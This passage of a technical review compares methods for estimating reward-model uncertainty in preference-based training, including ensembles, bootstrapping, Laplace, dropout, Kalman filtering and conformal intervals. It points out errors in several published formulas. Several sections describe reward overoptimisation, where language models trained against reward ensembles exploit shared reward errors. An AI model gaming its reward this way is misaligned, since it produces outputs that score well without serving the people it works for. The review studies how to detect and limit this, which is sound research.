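| Posterior | 1 | 0.44 | 0.049 |

Varying the prior draw across ensemble members captures uncertainty where there are no comparisons, and varying the data weights captures it where there are many. An ensemble that varies only one of them is overconfident in the region where the other is needed.

Dwaracherla and colleagues (2022) found that prior functions can significantly improve a neural ensemble's joint predictions (predictions about several inputs at once), and that bootstrapping helps further when the signal-to-noise ratio varies between inputs. Members trained on identical labels all fit the same noise, so their disagreement doesn't reflect how noisy the labels are. Random bootstrap weights change the fit more where labels conflict. The signal-to-noise ratio seems to vary in preference data, since Gleave and Irving found that noise varied greatly between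 comparisons of summaries.

More recent designs mostly keep some version of the random prior and drop the resampling. To save computation, many of them train only small reward heads on top of one shared language model, or low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to its layers. The head ensemble in *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving away from its random initial weights. With a linear head, this again amounts to a random prior draw, but the strength of the penalty has to match the scale of the initial weights. Let d be the number of weights, n the number of comparisons, s the standard deviation of the initial weights and λ the penalty setting. In that loss function the match requires

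λ = d / (2ns²)

If λ stays fixed as the dataset grows, the implied prior becomes narrower even though prior beliefs have not changed. Even with the right λ, the ensemble members have the spread shown in the "prior draws only" row, which is far too small where data are plentiful.

Ensembles can also lose their diversity during training. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained drones with an ensemble whose loss depends on the average and spread of its members' predictions. They report that the members can collapse to identical predictions under this loss alone, so they added a penalty that pulls the average standard deviation towards a chosen target and reinitialised the worst member before each round of training. Because the average disagreement is then a design setting, only its variation between states can carry information about uncertainty.

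### Why members can be wrong together

Disagreement between ensemble members reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with variance 0.75 and an individual part with variance 0.25. The members' rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.5, but the error of a five-member average has a standard deviation of 0.89. An interval of 1.96 member standard deviations around the average would contain the true reward only about 73% of the time, instead of 95%. With an unlimited number of members, this would rise only to about 74%.

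Pretraining is a source of shared errors because the ensemble members inherit the internal features that the pretrained network computes from each text. If the network represents a correct answer and a confident but wrong one almost identically, each member will tend to give them similar rewards, even if the members have different final layers. Random prior functions of the same features have the same limitation. Fine-tuning the whole network allows more variation, but the benefit of pretraining comes from staying close to the original features, a trade-off that Gleave and Irving point out.

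In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation by pretraining five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. They repeated this for three tasks and three model sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate. For example, the smallest models averaged 65.8% accuracy on summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

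The differences appeared when the models were used to select outputs. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. Two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers out of 16 more than half the time, in both summarisation and dialogue. Models from the same pretraining run as the selecting model scored its picks noticeably higher than models from other runs did, because they shared some of its errors. This gap remained in the largest models.

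Ensembles of five models with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both outperformed single models. But all five models shared a training corpus, an architecture and a preference dataset, and language models trained against them still learned to exploit errors the models had in common. Summaries became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

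Resampling the comparisons would not expose errors like these if they come from a tendency that all raters share, such as a preference for longer answers. In 2022, Bai and others trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data. The two models' scores grew further apart as training moved the language model away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that even this comparison may have understated the problem, because both reward models started from models with the same pretraining data.

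### Optimising a policy against an ensemble

A developer with a fixed reward model cannot ask raters about the new outputs that the language model produces during training. The usual response is to turn the members' scores into a single cautious reward. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- The mean of the members' rewards, which takes no account of disagreement.
- The minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation.
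- The mean minus λ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

Using the minimum score does not require choosing λ, but it is more pessimistic for larger ensembles. If scores are normally distributed, the minimum is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean for five members and 1.54 for ten.

They tested the rules using a 7-billion-parameter reward model, instead of human raters, to label pairs of answers. For the noisy-label experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. The ensemble members in the main experiments had 44 million parameters each. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation, meaning that the larger model's scores for the selected answers did not start to fall as n increased. The mean did not prevent it when the labels were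 noisy. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model on clean labels, and 70 to 75% higher on noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to eliminate in reinforcement learning. Training normally includes a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the language model and its starting point, to limit how far the model drifts. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

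Random label flips are a favourable test for an ensemble because they do not push all members in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and got more mixed results. They also found that taking the minimum of the members' rewards worked worse than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus one standard deviation.

They also identified a problem with using the minimum. Suppose one member scores answers A and B at 1.0 and 0.0, and another scores them at −4.0 and −3.5. The minimum is higher for B. Adding 10 to both of the second member's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but makes the minimum higher for A. To prevent this, they add a penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each training pair, which *RewardUQ* later adopted.

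### Deriving the cautious reward

Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are special or limiting cases of one formula. Let p be the distribution of rewards for an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays b times the KL divergence of Q from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

min over Q of E_Q[r] + b KL(Q‖p)

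Define Q* as the distribution proportional to p(r)e^(−r/b). The expression then equals

b KL(Q‖Q*) − b log E_p[e^(−r/b)]

The divergence cannot be negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the cautious reward is

−b log E_p[e^(−r/b)]

When b is very large, the adversary can barely change the probabilities, so the result is close to the mean. As b approaches zero, the adversary moves all the probability to the lowest reward, which gives the minimum. If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2b), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b).

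Suppose five members score a suspicious answer at 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −0.4, and a plain one at 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.2. The suspicious answer has the higher mean, 1.5 against 1.2. Its cautious reward depends strongly on b:

| b | Suspicious answer, full formula | Suspicious answer, variance penalty | Plain answer, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
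| 0.1 | −0.24 | −4.25 | 1.18 |

With b = 0.1, the variance penalty gives a reward far below every member's score, an error that Hahami and colleagues warn about. They still recommend the penalty as the default for small ensembles, because five or ten scores are too few to estimate the finer shape of p.

They also suggest setting b equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, which would remove the need to tune λ. But they acknowledge that the two weights have different purposes and don't have to be equal. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in reinforcement learning, the rule gives λ = 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments. Hahami and colleagues ran no training experiments, so nobody has yet shown that their default works better than a tuned λ.

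A posterior does not by itself imply caution either, since a developer who maximises expected reward would use only its mean. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version, from a different probabilistic view of control, in which uncertainty raises the reward to μ + σ²/(2b). A bonus for uncertainty makes sense when the learner can collect new comparisons, and Merk and colleagues add one to send their drone into poorly understood states. With a fixed dataset, the same bonus would reward the language model for producing outputs whose rewards are uncertain and will never be checked.

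### Penalising movement where the reward is uncertain

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, leave the reward alone and change the KL penalty instead. For a language model π that starts from π₀, they maximise the average of

R − σ² log(π/π₀)

where R is the members' mean reward for an answer and σ² their variance. Increasing the probability of an answer therefore costs more when the members disagree about it.

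They state that with a penalty weight of b the best policy is proportional to π₀ exp(R/(bσ²)). This cannot be right in general, because adding a constant to every reward changes this formula but not the optimisation problem. The correct solution is

π = π₀ exp((R − μ)/(bσ²) − 1)

where μ here is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Take b = 1 and two answers with equal rewards and equal starting probabilities, but variances of 0.5 and 2. The true optimum gives the more certain answer a probability of 74%, whatever the reward is. The published formula gives it 82% if both rewards are 1 and 18% if both are −1. Since the training algorithm uses the objective and not this formula, the error does not affect the experiments.

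Another theorem gives a lower bound on the best achievable true reward, using a penalty with its own weight β. As printed, the bound holds with higher probability as β shrinks towards zero, even though a smaller penalty leaves less room for error. The proof instead supports a probability of 1 − exp(−β²/M), where M is the number of possible prompts multiplied by the number of possible answers. For text, M is so large that β would have to be very large too for this probability to be much above zero.

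The main experiment used ten reward models based on Gemma-2B to train GPT-2, with a larger reward model as the judge. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with the ordinary KL penalty and 80 with the variance-weighted one:

| | Ordinary penalty | Variance-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward across policies | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Variance across policies | 0.076 | 0.012 |
| Share worse than the starting model | 29% | 5% |

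The difference in means was not statistically significant, so most of the benefit came from more consistent results. The comparison does not separate the effect of varying the penalty between answers from that of changing its average strength. An ordinary penalty with the same average strength as the variance-weighted one would be the natural control. Six other experiments used large language models instead of ensembles to supply a range of scores for each text. In all six, the share of policies worse than the starting model fell, by 5 to 29 percentage points.

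Their theory concerns how often independent random errors in the reward estimates would lead to a policy worse than the starting model. The main experiment measures a different risk because, as they describe it, they train all the policies against the same ten reward models. The 29% and 5% therefore measure variation between training runs with one fixed set of reward errors. Testing the theory would require a new ensemble for each policy. Even then, errors inherited from a shared pretrained model would violate the theory's assumption of independence.

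## Comparison with other ways of estimating reward uncertainty

Refitting a reward model on randomly reweighted comparisons is one way to estimate reward uncertainty. Other methods leave the comparisons unchanged and randomise something else, or train the model to output its own error bars. These methods measure different kinds of uncertainty, so some error bars shrink as comparisons accumulate, while others level off at a value set by the noise in the labels.

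| Method | What produces the spread | What the analyst sets | Computation | What the spread measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed loss | random data weights and prior draws | prior, β, λ | one fit per draw | epistemic uncertainty |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | random moves through weight space | prior, β | thousands of likelihood evaluations | epistemic uncertainty |
| Laplace approximation | curvature of the loss at the MAP estimate | prior, β | one fit and one matrix inverse | epistemic uncertainty |
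| Monte Carlo dropout | random removal of network units | dropout rate | one fit, several predictions | epistemic uncertainty at best |
| Subspace filtering | a Gaussian over a few hundred directions | prior, noise levels, β | one update per comparison | epistemic uncertainty within those directions |
| Mean-variance and quantile models | extra outputs of the network | form of the noise or quantile levels | one fit | noise in labels or ratings |
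| Conformal intervals | errors on held-out data | coverage level | one fit and a held-out set | noise and model error together |

All the methods that use the Bradley-Terry likelihood assume a value for the deliberateness β, even if they just leave it at 1. Of the implementations described here, only the perturbed loss includes the rater's knowledgeability λ. The others treat the rater's rewards as the true ones. An analyst could add λ to any method with an explicit posterior.

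### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, sample reward functions for Atari games from 12 ranked recordings of play. Their algorithm, Bayesian REX, first trains a network that turns each game screen into 64 features. It then freezes the network, which leaves a vector w of 64 linear weights to sample:

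1. Start from a random w of length 1.
2. Add a small Gaussian random number to each weight and rescale the result to length 1.
3. Divide the posterior density of the new vector by that of the old one. Move to the new vector with a probability equal to this ratio, or always if the ratio exceeds 1.
4. Record the current vector and repeat from step 2.

Over a long run, the sampler visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. It keeps the comparisons fixed, so unanimous labels cause no special difficulty, and it does not rely on a large-sample argument.

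Because the network is frozen, the algorithm can add up the features of each recording once. Each proposal then needs only 12 × 64 multiplications to find the recordings' total rewards. Brown and colleagues report 100,000 draws in about five minutes on a laptop. But these draws are far from independent. With the default step size, a proposal moves w by about 0.04, so a random walk needs roughly 600 moves to cover a distance of 1. If the posterior is broad, a chain of 200,000 steps covers that distance only about 300 times.

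The posterior also leaves out uncertainty about the features. Another reason it may be too narrow is that the likelihood treats the 66 pairs formed from 12 ranked recordings as separate judgements. A ranking of 12 items carries at most 29 bits of information, compared with 66 bits for 66 independent labels.

The prior gives equal density to all directions of w, subject to the constraint that the worst recording has a non-negative total reward. Because the length of w is fixed, rescaling the reward can no longer offset a change in β, so the results depend heavily on the assumed β. The 14-of-20 example is an extreme case, because a single weight of length 1 can only be +1 or −1. The posterior odds in favour of A are then e^(8β), where 8 is the number of wins minus losses. With β = 1, the probability that B is better is 0.03%, and with β = 0.1 it is 31%. Brown and colleagues set β to 1 for Atari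 and 50 for small grid worlds, rather than estimating it.

Their results show what a posterior can add to a single reward estimate. In Beam Rider, a policy that did nothing survived until the emulator timed out. Its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained policies, but its true score was zero. The 5th percentile of its return under the posterior was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the trained policy.

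The same check was misleading in Breakout, where the 5th percentile was −370 for a policy with a true score of 401 and 1.0 for an idle policy. The good policy played far better than any of the 12 recordings, so its reward was very uncertain. Adding one ranked recording from each policy raised the good policy's 5th percentile to 289 and lowered the idle policy's to −13.5. A low 5th percentile therefore indicates missing evidence about a policy, and that policy may be good or bad.

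### The Laplace approximation

For a linear reward, the Laplace approximation needs the MAP estimate and the curvature matrix H from the sandwich formula, evaluated at that estimate. With β = 1,

H = Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ

If the prior on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation τ, the reward gap between two new outputs whose features differ by d has the standard deviation

√(dᵀ (H + I/τ²)⁻¹ d)

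Any other value of β multiplies H by β² and changes the fitted probabilities. The calculation involves no randomness unless the analyst wants draws, which take almost no extra compute. With 4,096 features, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is manageable.

The same method can cover a low-rank adapter, with d as the difference between the gradients of the two outputs' rewards with respect to the adapter's weights, evaluated at the fitted values. This treats the network as linear near the fit. If the adapter has millions of weights, the full matrix is too large and the analyst has to approximate it as well.

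Implementations often simplify H even for a linear head. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because they change with the fit and would need recomputing at every step of active learning. These factors are never more than a quarter, so dropping them makes the data look at least four times as informative. In the 14-of-20 example with τ = 1, the standard deviation falls from 0.43 to 0.22, and it would be 0.22 for any other split of the twenty labels. With a fixed dataset, the factors need computing only once, so there is little reason to drop them.

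The printed formulas in *RewardUQ* also use two different priors. The fit minimises the average loss per comparison plus a penalty, while the curvature used for the error bars sums the loss over all comparisons, so with n comparisons the same penalty setting is n times as strong in the fit as in the error bars. In the running example, the stronger penalty would give a fitted gap of 0.16 instead of 0.69. With 62,000 comparisons and a penalty setting of 0.01, the fit implies a prior standard deviation of 0.04 for each weight, and the error bars imply 10.

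### The running example by four methods

With a single unknown, we can compute the posterior to any accuracy by numerical integration. In the 14-of-20 example with a standard normal prior, we can evaluate the posterior density at 18 points, spaced 0.25 apart from −1.25 to 3, and divide each value by the total. This is enough to get the mean and standard deviation to two decimal places. Computing the interval requires a finer grid.

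| Method | Mean gap | Standard deviation | Middle 95% | Chance that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights, no prior | 0.90 | 0.51 | −0.05 to 1.94 | 3.2% |
| Exponential weights, random prior draws | 0.71 | 0.42 | −0.12 to 1.55 | 4.7% |
| Laplace approximation | 0.69 | 0.43 | −0.15 to 1.53 | 5.4% |
| Numerical integration | 0.71 | 0.44 | −0.12 to 1.59 | 4.7% |

The last three rows share a prior and differ little. The perturbed refits reproduce some of the posterior's skew, which the Laplace approximation cannot do, but they are slightly too narrow. Leaving out the prior or changing the weights affects the answer much more than the choice of approximation does. With Bernoulli(0.5) weights, the chance that B is better was about 11%.

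With unanimous labels, the Laplace approximation came close to the posterior's width, while the perturbed refits were too narrow. The refits are better when the likelihood is wrong, because their spread better reflects how much the estimate would vary across new datasets.

When the reward is linear and the model is fairly well specified, the Laplace approximation gives about the same answer from one fit as the bootstrap gives from hundreds, so it is hard to improve on. The bootstrap is more attractive when the analyst distrusts the likelihood or can resample whole raters.

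### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and measures uncertainty by how much repeated predictions for the same input vary. *RewardUQ* implements this by training a language model with Direct Preference Optimization and applying dropout just before the final layer. The reward of an answer is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained model and its probability under the original model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

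A linear reward shows what determines the spread. Suppose dropout removes each feature with probability q and divides the surviving features by 1 − q to keep the average unchanged. The variance of a reward gap is then

q / (1 − q) × Σₖ θₖ² dₖ²

This formula does not include the number of comparisons. In the running example, with a fitted gap of 0.85 and q = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.28. If A had won 1,400 of 2,000 comparisons and the fitted gap were the same, the standard deviation would still be 0.28, but the posterior standard deviation would be 0.05. Training with dropout changes the fitted weights somewhat, but the spread still does not shrink to zero as the amount of data grows.

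The formula also gives a bad result when data are missing. If penalised training leaves the weight on citations at zero, removing the citation feature changes nothing, so the dropout estimate of uncertainty is zero even though there is no evidence about that weight. Deep networks can behave in more complicated ways, but there is no general reason to expect them to avoid this problem.

The dropout rate takes the place of an explicit prior, and the analyst usually tunes it. The rates that *RewardUQ* considers, from 0.01 to 0.1, would give standard deviations between 0.09 and 0.28 in the example. The main advantage of dropout is that it saves computation, since one trained model can produce any number of predictions.

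### Filtering in a parameter subspace

A full posterior over a neural network's weights needs a very large covariance matrix. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this by letting the weights vary in only 200 directions. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight comparisons and records its weights along the way. The main directions in which the weights moved define the subspace, and the final weights are its origin.

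The method then tracks a Gaussian over the 200 coordinates with an extended Kalman filter. For each new comparison, the filter predicts the probability of each choice, approximates that probability as a linear function of the coordinates, and updates the mean and covariance in closed form. It uses each comparison only once. To sample a reward model, the method draws 200 numbers and converts them back into network weights.

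The filter saves a lot of time when labels arrive one by one. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 further comparisons each, it took about 12 minutes, against 355 for a Laplace approximation and 780 for Markov chain Monte Carlo on the last layer. The baselines retrained on all the data after every label. With a fixed dataset, they would train only once, so the filter's advantage would be much smaller. The filter's result also depends on the order of the comparisons, unlike the exact posterior for a fixed reward.

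Zhou and Biyik scored each method on how well it predicted held-out labels as it received more comparisons. PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, but its lead over last-layer Monte Carlo was not statistically significant (p = 0.064). Different priors complicate the comparison with Laplace, which used a prior standard deviation of 0.03 per weight, while PreferenceEKF used 0.26 per coordinate. Choosing informative questions instead of random ones did not significantly improve PreferenceEKF's results (p = 0.077), although it did help the ensemble.

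The filter treats a label as the predicted probability plus Gaussian noise with a constant variance of 0.07. But a label that is 1 with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p = 0.7. The filter also uses each label twice, once for each trajectory, with separate noise. One comparison then adds 2 × 0.21² / 0.07 = 1.26 to the precision of the gap, compared with 0.21 under the Bradley-Terry model. For 14 wins in 20 and a standard normal prior, the filter's standard deviation would be about 0.2, less than half the correct value.

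Performance was sensitive to all the noise levels, which were chosen by a search. As with the Bernoulli weights in PSPL, settings that perform well do not necessarily give uncertainty estimates of the right width. The method also assigns no uncertainty to directions outside the subspace. A developer could partly address this by adding directions in which the warm-up data contain no variation.

The simulated raters in the main experiments have β = 7, which makes 5 to 15% of labels wrong. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels instead, no method predicted those labels well. They attribute this to differences between annotators, which a single Gaussian around one reward function cannot represent.

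### Models that output their own spread

Mean-variance reward models treat each answer's reward as random and learn both its mean and its variance. If the difference between two rewards has mean μ and variance v, a standard approximation for the probability of preferring the first answer is

σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

A larger variance thus has the same effect as a lower deliberateness. Both are hard to tell apart from the size of the reward. A 70% win rate fits a reward gap of 0.85 with no variance just as well as it fits a gap of 1.13 with a variance of 1 for each answer. We cannot tell which is right, however many times we compare those two answers. The variance can be estimated only if the model shares information across many pairs.

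Even when the variance predicted by a mean-variance reward model can be estimated, it measures how much judgements of an answer vary. More data make the estimate more accurate but don't reduce the variance itself, so *RewardUQ* classes it as aleatoric uncertainty. Training several mean-variance models and comparing their means would add an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Quantile models drop the assumption that the spread is Gaussian. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to predict a series of quantiles for the rating an answer will receive. The loss for the 0.9 quantile is 0.9 per unit of error when the prediction is too low and 0.1 when it is too high, so the best prediction is the value that 90% of ratings fall below. Their method, UARM, uses the median as the reward. It needs numerical ratings, which an offline dataset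 of comparisons doesn't contain.

### Conformal intervals

Predicted quantiles can be wrong, so UARM corrects them with conformal prediction, which sets interval widths from errors on held-out data. The quantiles divide the range of ratings into segments of equal predicted probability. For each held-out answer, UARM tries the narrowest single segment, then the narrowest block of two adjacent segments, and so on until the block contains the actual rating. It then finds the smallest number of segments that is enough for at least 90% of the held-out answers and uses that number for every new answer.

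If the new and held-out answers are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the intervals contain at least 90% of new ratings on average. This holds even if the quantile model is poor, and it requires no prior or choice model. The proof also requires each narrowest block to contain the smaller ones, which can fail when raters split into two groups, as they might over a controversial answer.

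Average coverage does not guarantee coverage for a particular answer. Pan and colleagues prove coverage for individual answers only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and only if the learned quantiles converge to the true ones and the distribution of ratings has a single peak. They acknowledge that exchangeability also breaks down once a language model trains against the reward and starts to write unfamiliar answers.

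These intervals predict the next rating, so they reflect both rating noise and errors in the model. In the running example, if a rater prefers A 70% of the time, any prediction set that contains the next label 90% of the time must include both A and B, whether it is based on 20 comparisons or 20,000. A posterior over the reward gap, by contrast, would be very narrow after 20,000 comparisons.

UARM nevertheless gives answers with wide intervals less influence in training. This helps when an interval is wide because the model's estimate is uncertain, but it discards useful information when raters simply disagree about an answer whose median rating is well established. The conversion from intervals to noise also contains an error. It divides the full width of the interval, rather than half, by the normal multiplier (1.645 for a 90% interval), which doubles the noise standard deviation and makes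 the variance four times too large.

Pan and colleagues compare UARM with 12 other uncertainty methods on three datasets. Each method ranks the test answers by uncertainty, and the score is its accuracy on the half it considers most certain. The table gives R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
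| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 |
| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM came first on every dataset, and none of the 12 alternatives resamples the data. However, each method selects its own half of the answers. The reported errors imply that on UltraFeedback the ratings had a variance of about 3.4 in the random half, 1.9 in UARM's half and 1.3 in the ensemble's, so the tasks were not equally hard. The scores also depend on how accurate each method's predictions are, and they do not show whether the intervals reach 90% coverage. The results cover offline prediction, and broader tests of language model training are left to future work.

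### RewardUQ and the problem of scoring uncertainty

Most measures used to compare uncertainty methods assess forecasts of labels. The expected calibration error groups predictions into bins and averages the distance between the predicted probability and the observed frequency. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the label, coded as 0 or 1. For a pair that A wins 70% of the time, a forecast of 0.7 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.21, whether the forecast is based on 20 comparisons or 2,000. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and second-lowest Brier score in a test on one task, but neither result establishes that its posterior has the right width.

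*RewardUQ* adds measures for evaluating reward intervals. It gives each answer a reward interval and uses these intervals to compute upper and lower bounds on the probability that one answer is preferred to another. One measure, the expected bound calibration error, grows when observed preference frequencies fall outside the bounds. This measure cannot detect intervals that are too wide, because bounds of 0 and 1 always score perfectly.

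The main ranking score therefore also rewards confidence. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' reward intervals do not overlap. Let w be the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, CT the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and CF the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. The score is

CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw), with α = 0.2

This score still depends heavily on accuracy, as three invented models show:

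| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |
| Informative uncertainty | 90% | 70% | 3% | 0.65 |
| No uncertainty estimate, more accurate | 92% | 92% | 8% | 0.68 |

The second model avoids 70% of its confident mistakes but scores lower than a model that is two points more accurate and has no uncertainty estimate.

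Requiring that the intervals not overlap also ignores errors that the two rewards share. Suppose three ensemble members give A rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and B rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Each member scores A exactly 1 higher than B, but the intervals for A and B overlap. The penalty that keeps rewards near zero reduces this problem for the ensembles, although some of the selected configurations omit the penalty.

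The study compares four methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters.
- Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random masks.
- A linear head with a Laplace approximation.

It trains them on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the Tulu 3 dataset (273,000), and tests them on RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The base models are either Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The adapter ensemble and dropout use base models of at most 4 billion parameters because these two methods take a lot of compute.

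The linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better with UltraFeedback. The size and origin of the base model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that keep the language model frozen scored much higher with a Skywork base, but with a generic base they did worse than the two methods that train the language model itself. Scores rose less and less as the base model grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

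This is useful advice, but it concerns accuracy as much as uncertainty. A Skywork base brings information from roughly 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains, and better features help any head rank answers. The methods are also hard to compare because their intervals use different multipliers. Ensembles and dropout use two standard deviations on either side of the reward, while the linear head uses half of one, and its simplified curvature already narrows the interval. A different multiplier could change the order of the methods.

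The results also don't directly test the bootstrap, because neither of the study's two ensembles resamples the comparisons. The ensemble in Zhou and Biyik's experiments doesn't either; its members differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Hao and colleagues compared bootstrapped draws with a nearly exact posterior, but they used demonstrations instead of comparisons and measured only regret.

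For linear rewards, an experimenter could easily run the Pólya-Gamma sampler on a real preference dataset with frozen features and compare its intervals for reward gaps with those from perturbed refits and the Laplace approximation. All three methods would use the same features, prior and β, so any difference between the intervals would come from the approximation.
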